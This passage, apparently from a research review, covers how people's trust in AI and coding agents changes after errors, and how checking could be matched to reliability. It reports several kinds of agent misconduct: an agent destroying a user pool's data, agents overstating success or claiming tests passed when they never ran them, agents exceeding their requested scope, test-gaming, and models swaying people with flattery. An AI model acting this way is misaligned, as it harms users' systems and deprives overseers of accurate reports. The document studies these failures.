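When students were unsure of an answer, seeing the model succeed four times raised its influence by 5 percentage points, while seeing it fail four times lowered it by 28. Jones and colleagues conclude from this that trust starts high and that people lose it rather than build it up. However, a model that already persuades 90% of people has little room to gain influence. When students were sure of their answer, four successes raised the model's influence by 29 points and four failures lowered it by 27. Failures did not clearly have a larger effect than successes when there was room for influence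 to rise, but with about 40 to 60 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

A model's good record can also lead people to give up correct answers. These students had the right answer and were, on average, 95% confident in it, but 67% gave it up because a model that had been right four times argued for the wrong one.

Conversation seems to reduce the trust lost after failures. After four visible errors, 21% of students still followed the model when it argued for its answer, but only 6% did when it just stated one. An agent that explains its latest fix persuasively might likewise keep some of a developer's trust after several bad fixes.

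*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use a generative AI tool. In the study, 577 US adults saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Between one error and five, bids fell by about a third of a standard deviation, which was proportionally less than the fall in the tool's success rate from 90% to 50%.

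Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than errors on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux had found with mathematics problems. Bids were only slightly lower after easy errors than after hard ones (23 and 25 cents), and the difference was not significant. However, easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

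Participants in that experiment watched all the errors before deciding how much to rely on the tool. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) instead followed people from one prediction to the next. Their trust generally grew as they saw that the system was accurate. When they trusted it and ended up with a worse answer than their own, they trusted it less on the next task, and their accuracy then fell. The analysis was exploratory, so it is better evidence that individual failures reduce trust than of how much they reduce it.

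### Early errors, late errors and recovery

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), early errors did lasting damage to trust, but only among people who knew the subject. Experienced participants who saw errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly as the system improved. Of 27 such participants, 8 described a small increase in trust. Those who saw correct results first were more willing to keep using the system when it later made mistakes. Novices may have been less affected because they could not recognise the early errors.

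Other studies suggest that late errors matter more. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Most participants saw one mistake, at the beginning, the end or a random point. They found that timing and severity both affected trust, and warn that designers could inflate trust by making a sequence end well. But participants rated their trust only once, just after the last image, when a final mistake was still fresh.

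The robot studies that Freel and colleagues review also conflict on when a failure damages trust most. In one study, a failure at the end of a task did the most damage, and in another, severe errors at the beginning did. Neither pattern is established for coding agents, whose users may work with them for months and form a new opinion after each job.

Trust can recover after a failure if the system then works well, but it does not always. In a driving study by Kraus et al., trust fell after malfunctions and after the car asked the driver to take over, then returned during error-free driving. Telling drivers about the system's limits in advance prevented the fall. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected trust, but trust then declined in both groups instead of following the changes in reliability.

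A driver can watch for an hour and see nothing go wrong, but a developer who stops using an agent after one bad fix doesn't see any later successes.

### Apologies and explanations

Agents often apologise when users point out an error. Most research on whether this helps concerns robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than a denial, and a denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated. Another failure did more damage after a promise than after a simpler response.

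*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. In an experiment with repeated failures, none of the robot's responses restored trust to its original level, though the robot may have failed again before trust could recover. In another study, blaming outside circumstances was the most effective explanation, and admitting a problem of integrity was the least effective. This result fits poorly with the advice to accept blame, but it suggests that an apology for a coding mistake will work better than one for a false report.

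*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared formulaic chatbot apologies with ones that expressed empathy or explained the error. Users generally preferred explanations, but disagreed about what they wanted after a hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Every condition included an apology, so the study does not show whether apologising restores trust.

An explanation can also restore too much trust. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why a system might err raised trust and reliance even when the system did not deserve it. An AI agent can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake, and its next action may not match its apology. *From Apology to Action* (2026) therefore compares agents' apologies with their later choices in games where they can choose whether to cooperate.

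The developer in the shop can run a similar test by seeing whether the error comes back. Tang and colleagues found that when one session contained a failure, the next session in the same project also contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Difficult projects probably account for part of that gap.

Human-like behaviour may change how people judge a machine's errors. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that people treat an expressive robot's mistake less like a malfunction and more like a social violation. A coding agent that apologises warmly might prompt the same reaction, but the research was on physical robots.

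### Whether a capable reputation makes a failure worse

If users lose trust because an error surprises them, the same error should reduce trust more in a model with a reputation for high capability. But that reputation could also protect the model, because users may dismiss the error as a rare exception.

The University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is the closest direct test. Researchers gave more than 300 working adults descriptions of workplace decisions that relied on AI. They described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then told participants that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Participants who had read that the AI was competent were more forgiving of minor errors, but trust fell sharply in both groups after major errors.

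This suggests that reputation protects a model from small failures but not from large ones. But the announcement gives no effect sizes, and "whatever the description" leaves unclear whether the two AIs lost the same amount of trust or ended at the same level. Suppose trust started at 6 out of 7 for the competent AI and 5 for the neutral one, and major errors brought both down to 2. Reputation would then make no difference to the final level of trust, but the competent AI would have lost more. Participants also only imagined using the AI and had no work to check.

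Two users can lose a similar amount of trust in a model without both changing how they check its work. Suppose one developer believes that a flagship model makes serious errors in 1% of discount fixes and checks none of them, while another believes that a small model does so in 10% and checks them all. Each gives the model's reputation as much weight as 20 past jobs, and each then sees one serious error. The flagship's user now estimates an error rate of 1.2 in 21, or 5.7%, and the small model's user estimates 3 in 21, or 14.3%. Both estimates rise by four to five percentage points. The flagship's user starts checking because their estimate is now above the 5.6% threshold, while the small model's user was already above it and keeps checking as before.

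No published study appears to have shown people the same agent error attributed to a stronger and a weaker model, then measured how closely they checked the next piece of work. Such an experiment would need to record checking as well as trust.

### What users do next

Most failures in the coding sessions did little lasting harm. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.5% led only to extra work and lost trust for the developer, and that 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 of the 16,118 episodes, the damage was hard to reverse.

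The log showed how the problem ended in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues present this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. But they had selected episodes in which a developer reacted, so errors that agents caught unprompted would mostly be missing. Developers who gave up on the agent or quietly repaired the code themselves would also have left little trace.

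One of the worst sessions involved a user pool, the cloud service component that stores an application's user accounts. The developer, swearing repeatedly, complained that the agent's solution had changed the pool and destroyed existing users' data. An error message then showed that another change by the agent would have deleted the pool again. The agent admitted this and wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely."

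The developer reverted the code and had to recover the system's state by hand. The developer kept using the agent but told it to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery. Trust had clearly fallen, and the developer responded by giving the agent less freedom.

Reactions also vary among people who use language models for other purposes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example.

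A consumer survey suggests that many people would respond to a costly mistake much as the developer did. *The Delegation Contract*, by the consultancy Blackbox, asked 1,050 people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan what they would do if an AI agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% said they would stop using the agent, while 55% would restrict it to tasks that did not involve money. The other 31% would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own.

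Respondents were predicting how they would react to an imagined loss, and people who have actually lost the money may react more strongly. Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, also argues for the kind of controls on agents that Blackbox recommends. The last answer combines continuing to use the agent with accepting the blame, though someone might do the first without the second. Respondents also had no option to keep the agent and check its bookings, although 77% wanted a human to approve an agent's actions beforehand.

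## Whether trust falls too far after a failure

Trust fell after visible errors in most of the experiments on failure, but this is not always a mistake. An agent that has just broken a website's checkout usually deserves less trust than it did the day before. The claim that users overreact assumes that one failure is weak evidence about an agent's average reliability, that users' trust falls by more than this evidence warrants, and that the excess drop leads to worse results. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a developer might lose far too much confidence in an agent but respond only by reading a few more diffs, which may not make the results worse.

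### How far one failure should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far trust should fall after a failure. It combines a person's earlier belief with how likely the new evidence was under each possibility. For a system that either succeeds or fails, a Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe the earlier belief. It is a curve over success rates *r* from 0 to 1, with height proportional to *r*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *r*)^(*b* − 1). The expected success rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

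A failure has probability 1 − *r*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by 1 − *r*, which adds one to *b*. A success multiplies it by *r*, which adds one to *a*. Updating therefore means counting successes in *a* and failures in *b*. Some of the counts can represent reputation or experience with similar models instead of actual jobs. Laplace's rule is the special case in which both counts start at one.

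Suppose three developers all expect an agent to get 95% of discount fixes right, but for different reasons.

| Basis of the belief | Successes and failures it is worth | After one more success | After one more failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long use | 190 and 10 | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Some use | 19 and 1 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Reputation | 1.9 and 0.1 | 96.7% | 63.3% |

A fall of 32 percentage points is correct for the developer who knows the agent only by reputation, but it would be a gross overreaction for the developer who has seen it do 200 jobs. One failure is weak evidence only when compared with a long record, which many users of a new model don't have. How much a reputation should count is a matter of judgement. A published test with thousands of tasks might count for far more than two jobs if the tasks resembled the shop's.

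By the same arithmetic, a reputation for high capability could make a failure more or less damaging to trust. If a person's belief carries as much weight as *n* jobs and the expected success rate is *m*, a failure lowers that rate by *m* / (*n* + 1). A flagship model's name may raise *m*, which makes the fall slightly larger, but it may also raise *n*, which makes the fall smaller.

### Small changes in belief and large changes in behaviour

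The developer whose belief is worth 20 jobs now expects an error rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. This modest rise crosses the 5.6% threshold for checking a discount fix. Before the failure, each ten-minute check would have saved 9 minutes on average, and now it saves 17. The developer should therefore go from checking no discount fixes to checking all of them, though a colleague who saw only the change in behaviour might mistake it for panic.

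For the same reason, the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion don't show how far participants' belief in the model fell. Participants faced an all-or-nothing choice, so a small loss of confidence was enough to make them reject the model. In the larger air travel experiment, people who had watched the model still overestimated it, yet many chose their own worse predictions, possibly because they were overconfident in themselves.

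### Separate weights for successes and failures

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid after each of its successes and failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested which ones they remembered. In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two pictures, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

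Correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right. The researchers conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, but Bayes' rule produces the same pattern when successes and failures are weighted equally. At an expected success rate of 75%, a failure lowers the expectation three times as much as a success raises it, because the failure is more surprising. If failures and successes changed trust by the same amount, trust in an aid that was right 80% of the time would climb to the top of the scale.

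Trust does seem to be biased by whether the user's final answer is right, even when the aid makes the same kind of mistake. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then advised them wrongly, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one. Part of the gap may arise because people are more likely to switch when they trust the aid more, so their trust has further to fall.

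Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to separate surprise from a real imbalance. Their model represents trust after task *i* as a Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, and predicts that a person will report its mean:

trust after task *i* = *α*ᵢ / (*α*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ)

A success adds a weight *w*ˢ to *α*, and a failure adds a weight *w*ᶠ to *β*. If the two weights are equal, predicted trust changes as it does in the counting examples. If *w*ᶠ is larger, a failure counts as more evidence than a success.

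The model was fitted to data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector, again 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. It described most participants well, but some people's trust swung widely, and four almost always reported very low trust.

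Unequal weights have a lasting effect. Over many tasks with a system of reliability *r*, predicted trust settles at

*r* × *w*ˢ / (*r* × *w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) × *w*ᶠ).

With equal weights, trust settles at *r*. Guo and Yang use a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50 as an illustration. With those values, trust over long use settles at 78% for a system that is right 90% of the time.

The picture experiment shows a milder shortfall in trust. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If trust had settled by then, failures counted roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes. This is some evidence of overreaction, but this interpretation assumes that trust ratings are estimates of accuracy. In the drone study, trust meant an attitude about whether the drones would help with the mission, so a heavier weight on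 failures may partly reflect the failures' consequences for the mission.

The imbalance can also reverse. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned to interpret an AI that stated its confidence in each answer. When the AI was overconfident, their general trust changed more after wrong answers than after right ones, with fitted learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. When it was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. People seem to have learned most from the answers that best showed how the AI's confidence was misleading, and a fixed prejudice against machines that make mistakes would not produce this reversal.

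Under both Bayes' rule and Guo and Yang's model, the first failure changes trust more than the tenth, but the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. Experiments in which early or late errors do more lasting damage are therefore evidence against both, unless people have reason to think the system has changed. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that the timing of errors no longer significantly affected reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. Users of coding agents usually have that control.

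### Beliefs compared with the Bayesian standard

A researcher needs to know how much evidence a person's earlier belief was worth to show that their trust fell too far. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants about this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, where it was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Before each task, they estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. They also said what their estimate would become if that answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong.

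The gap between the two hypothetical answers should equal 1 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the strength of the belief, measured in jobs. That makes *n* about 20 for the developer who answers 95.2% and 90.5%, and two for the one who answers 96.7% and 63.3%.

Participants then updated in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, so they underreacted. Noisy answers to the hypothetical questions would tend to make this estimate too small, and fewer than half of the 7,200 trials passed the strictest quality checks. The analysis also combined successes and failures, so a weak response to successes could hide an excessive response to failures.

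In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids also differed less between groups than the evidence warranted. By Laplace's rule, someone who saw one error in ten attempts would expect the tool to succeed 83% of the time, and someone who saw five errors would expect 50%. With 50 cents at stake, the chance to use the tool would be worth 42 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 17 cents. Actual bids differed by 6 cents. They were low even after one error, at 27 cents, but winning also depended on the participant writing a good prompt. Since every group saw at least one error, the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

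*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Suppose the shop's developer is unsure whether an agent's error rate is 3% or 10%. An error is 3.3 times as likely at the higher rate, while a clean fix is only 1.08 times as likely at the lower rate, so an error is much stronger evidence. If the finding carries over to agents, the developer is more likely to overreact to each clean fix than to the failure.

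### When a steep fall is right

These comparisons assume that all failures and all jobs are alike, but a failure may reveal a whole class of errors. Suppose only about two of the developer's 20 past jobs involved discount codes, and the agent now gets a discount wrong. An estimate of 90.5% may still be fair for repairs in general, but the estimate for discount codes should be nearer 63%, because the relevant record is only about two jobs.

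Users don't always separate tasks in this way. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief about three points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks were quite different. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, but that standard is too strict for a real model, whose abilities on different tasks are likely to be related. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that the students set their trust task by task. They withdrew it most clearly when an action was irreversible and visible to other people.

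Some students also regretted delegating when the output was correct, because the agent had taken actions they had not authorised. These cases would count as successes if researchers looked only at whether the output was correct.

A failure sometimes changes the user's estimate of the possible loss more than their estimate of the error rate. The developer had assumed that catching a faulty discount fix saves 300 minutes of refunds and repairs. If a failure shows that it saves 1,200 minutes, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile drops from 5.6% to 1.4%. Checking every fix is then right even for someone who still believes the error rate is 3%.

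Dishonest reports do more damage because they cast doubt on earlier successes. Suppose the developer counted 19 successes but accepted 12 of them based only on the agent's own reports. The agent then reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. Those 12 jobs may have gone well, but the developer no longer has good evidence that they did. Excluding them leaves seven successes and two failures, which lowers expected success from 95% to 78%.

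A new release also makes an agent's past record less informative. Guo and Yang note that their model assumes constant ability, which an updated agent doesn't have. If the developer gives the old version's 19 successes and one failure a tenth of their former weight, they count as 1.9 and 0.1, and a single new failure again lowers the estimate to 63%. In the week after an update, a long-standing customer can therefore be right to react to a failure as sharply as a newcomer would.

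### What excessive distrust costs

When a user loses too much trust in an agent, the harm depends on what the user does next. Suppose the agent's true error rate on discount fixes is 3%, but after one unlucky failure the developer believes it is 9.5%. If the developer checks each fix, that wastes 4.6 minutes per fix on average. If the developer instead spends an hour making each repair by hand, the waste is about 51 minutes, even if those repairs are perfect.

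The experiments on algorithm aversion resemble the second case. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* reports a drop in accuracy after misplaced trust, but this is weaker evidence of harm because the researchers did not assign the bad experiences at random. People who were more easily misled may also have been less accurate generally.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how easily such a pattern can mislead. After the AI made an apparently obvious mistake, participants revised their next estimate toward or away from the AI's advice in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But the researchers inferred these mistakes partly from cases in which a very confident participant received contrary advice and barely changed their estimate. Stubborn people would produce more of these cases and also revise less on the next task. With statistical controls,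 the evidence was mixed.

Users of agents seem to respond to failures mostly by managing the agent differently. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users each considered five types of failure, such as exceeding the requested scope or falsely reporting an action. Users who had experienced a type of failure were more willing to delegate again, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, than users who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also judged it less serious. Surveys about imagined failures may therefore exaggerate how many users would stop using the agent.

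The study recruited frequent users, so this comparison leaves out anyone who had abandoned agents after a bad experience. Among users who had experienced a failure, the most common lasting response was to change their instructions. Misleading reports and attempts to game a test more often led users to verify the work by hand.

One participant's agent went beyond its task, so they threw away its changes and redid the fix. They rated the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again, so a trust questionnaire would have recorded almost no reaction. But since then, they have made a habit of reading diffs before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Conversely, students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues suspected a consistently wrong model of making mistakes but followed it anyway.

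### Trust that returns too soon

A developer who expected a 95% success rate before a failure needs 19 successes in a row to return to that expectation, because a 95% rate means 19 successes for every failure. This holds whether the original belief carried the weight of two jobs or 200. The developer with the 20-job record could stop checking discount fixes after 16 successes. But the ten-minute check misses 40% of serious errors, so a fix that passes it counts as only about 0.6 of a success, and the developer should wait for about 26 such fixes.

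People can recover their trust much faster than that. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of driving automation, found that trust dropped sharply when drivers saw that the system was imperfect, then gradually returned over three intersections without further trouble. Three intersections are not much evidence that a system is reliable, unless drivers saw it make many decisions at each one.

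Trust can recover while errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested a robot designed to help people bathe. Ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it began to make mistakes, then rose almost to their original level even though the mistakes continued. Participants may have forgotten the earlier mistakes too quickly or realised that their first reaction was too strong for such mild errors, and the ratings fit both explanations.

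A persuasive system can still influence people who know it has made mistakes. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned that a language model had been wrong on two of four questions. When it argued for a false answer to the fifth, they still moved towards that answer by about 23 points on average, though this result comes from only 21 students. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. An agent might therefore regain a developer's trust by praising them for spotting its mistake, even if it has not improved.

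### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would first control the evidence developers see. Researchers could show some developers an agent's record of 20 discount fixes, including one failure, and give others only a description of the model. Everyone would estimate the agent's success rate and answer the two hypothetical questions that Biswas and colleagues used, so that the researchers could work out how many jobs of evidence each person's belief was equivalent to. The agent would then make the same harmless error for half of each group and no error for the rest. A developer whose 95% belief was equivalent to 20 jobs of evidence should drop to 90.5% after the error. If such developers typically dropped to 75%, while those who saw no error hardly changed their estimates, the error would have lowered their belief too far.

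Researchers would also need to track behaviour separately from stated trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this for reliance. In each round, participants give their own answer, see the AI's advice, make a final decision, learn the outcome and rate their trust. For agents, the software would also have to log people's checks on later jobs, some of which would contain planted errors, and whether people went back to doing the work by hand.

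Finally, the study would compare each developer's time and errors with those of someone who followed the checking rule with the correct error rate. It would have to cover at least 20 or 30 jobs after the failure, because a shorter study could not distinguish a developer who overchecks three fixes, losing about a quarter of an hour, from one who never trusts the agent again.

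## Ways to match checking to reliability

Anything that simply lowers trust will help users who never check a flagship model's work but harm users who gave up on agents after one bad fix, so the two groups need opposite advice.

### What a remedy has to achieve

A good remedy makes users accept more of the good output and reject more of the bad. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and a company tries two ways to improve its developers' judgement.

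| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| General warning | 56 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Useful remedy | 75 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The warning makes developers reject a fifth of the changes they would otherwise have accepted, without making them better at telling good changes from bad ones. They catch three more errors but also reject 14 more good changes. The warning could still save time overall if errors take long enough to fix. For example, if each caught error saves 300 minutes and redoing a rejected good change takes 60, the warning saves 900 minutes and wastes 840.

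Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies for overreliance. They had 400 people answer law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance that left them to work out the answer. The remedies generally reduced overreliance but also reduced useful reliance. Only the disclaimer improved people's decisions overall, and only on the reasoning questions. Each person answered just two of those questions, so the benefit may not extend to others. The guidance also took people significantly longer to use.

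### Taking part in the agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people supervise an agent better when they take part in its work. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks. Half could edit the agent's plan, and the others had to accept it. Within each half, some approved or corrected every step as the agent carried out the plan, while the rest let the agent run on its own.

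The table shows how often the agent got the right result in three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

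The currency plan looked sensible but put both exchanges into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless someone split the step. Among people who could not edit the plan, more than 80% trusted it to produce the right result, and about half still trusted the result afterwards. Most people who could edit the plan did not fix it.

Editing made the good plans slightly worse, and significantly fewer people ended up with the right alarms. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Watching the execution therefore helped, though about three-quarters of the people who watched still ended up with the wrong trip.

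He and colleagues conclude that taking part did not calibrate people's trust. Their measure of trust in plans is questionable because it counted trusting any imperfect plan as a mistake. The plan for a credit card payment was imperfect, but the agent carried it out correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the Japan trip counted as trustworthy, although it nearly always led to the wrong trip. The currency task is better evidence that a plausible plan can mislead people, because its plan always failed if nobody changed it.

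Involvement also had drawbacks. People found the work more demanding and were less confident in it, and those involved in both stages needed about ten extra minutes in a study meant to take half an hour. Current agents plan much better than GPT-3.5, so users have fewer flaws to fix and are more likely to make a good plan worse. But the participants were following instructions someone else had written. A developer who knows the shop's discount policy may be better at spotting flaws, but would still need to check the result, since the agent in the study failed about a third of the time even with a top-rated plan.

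### Showing the agent's uncertainty

An agent could tell users which parts of its work it is unsure about. In *Keeping Agents Honest* (2026), Asisof, Sou and Nißen argue that cues such as "I'm not sure" prompt users to verify a response. Based on an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, they report that verification improved users' experience. People who verified a response by reading the agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who checked its sources, but they found the process smoother. Lower reliance is an improvement only if people mostly stop relying on wrong answers. An explanation also comes from the same agent as the answer, so it isn't independent evidence in the way a source can be.

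Other experiments also show that cues lower reliance more clearly than they improve judgement. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (2026), Asrzad, Tripathi and Li found that people relied less on an AI's predictions when it expressed uncertainty. The drop was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, half of which the model had answered wrongly. Highlighting the model's uncertain words made people agree with it more. Showing its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning made them search the web and follow links less, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already. Neither kind of display reliably improved their accuracy.

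Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similar misunderstanding in interviews with eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, adding, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the cited source. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source information slightly changed how people saw an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. That is reasonable, since they no longer needed those cues to judge it. Users of agents often never find out whether an answer was right, so a misleading cue could affect them for longer.

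Uncertainty cues take little effort to read, but their value depends on how well the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the AI whose confidence matched its accuracy, compared with 7.2 with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of the people with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognised the mismatch.

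Users can easily correct for confidence that is always 10 points too high once they know about it. Confidence that is equally high for good and bad work is much harder to use. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both problems in coding agents. After an agent attempted a task, another agent running on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

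| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC (0.5 is guessing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate would correct the average, but a developer would still have little idea which changes to read. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates less overconfident, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so they were no better at identifying errors. The instruction may have helped Claude and Gemini tell good code from bad, but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

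These models are about a year old, and better signals may exist. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success more accurately from the model's internal activity than from its output. But they tested small open models, and users of commercial agents can't see this activity unless the maker provides a measure of it.

### Comparing reports with the record

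Users cannot find an error by reading an agent's report if the agent missed the error or left it out. The checking rule's *d* is zero for such errors, however carefully the user reads. Any agent or colleague who later continues the work from the report will inherit the mistake.

In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, agents that made false claims had often done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the upload had gone to the wrong place. Another ran a tool that looks for faults in code and reported "All clean". It had kept only the line of output with the number of files checked, 236, which showed only that the tool had run. A later check found a formatting error.

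The researchers analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. This share could differ among false claims that nobody noticed. Dealing with a disputed claim took a median of three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded response and execution time.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing a report's claims with the agent's record and giving the closest check to the claims that determine what gets merged or released. For the discount repair, the developer could ask which version of the code the tests ran on and whether those tests included an order with two discount codes. A wrong count of edited files would matter much less.

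Software can do some of this checking. The researchers built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Nobody has yet tested whether users make better decisions with the detector. The detector needs a complete record and checks only what the report claims, so an agent could avoid alarms by reporting less.

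### Keeping a record for each kind of task

An agent's reliability varies from task to task, so the developer could keep separate counts of jobs checked and errors found for discount fixes, page layouts and database changes.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest test of whether such feedback helps. During practice, another 126 people learned whether each answer was right, how well the AI had done overall, and whether its confidence was too high or too low. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its correct advice, so their accuracy did not improve. Simply hearing that an AI is overconfident could make people less willing to follow its advice, so the feedback may not have caused this result.

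A good record on single jobs can also mislead users about how reliably an agent will complete a series of them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, where each request built on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of the drop is to be expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on each request has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 without an error. The agents did better than 36% partly because they sometimes repaired earlier mistakes.

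Dividing a record by task also leaves few jobs in each category, and the record stops growing when the user stops checking. The developer could keep checking one discount fix in five at random. With the newer model from the earlier example, which makes serious errors in 3% of fixes, this would waste less than a minute per fix on average. But if an update raised the error rate to 12%, the developer would go through about 70 fixes on average before a random check caught an error.

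### Writing the test first

Suppose a customer buys a $100 item with codes for 20% and 10% off. The shop applies both discounts to the full price, so the customer should pay $70. An agent that misunderstands the policy might charge $72 and write a test that expects $72, and its code will pass that test. If the developer writes a test for $70 before the agent starts, the mistake will show up immediately.

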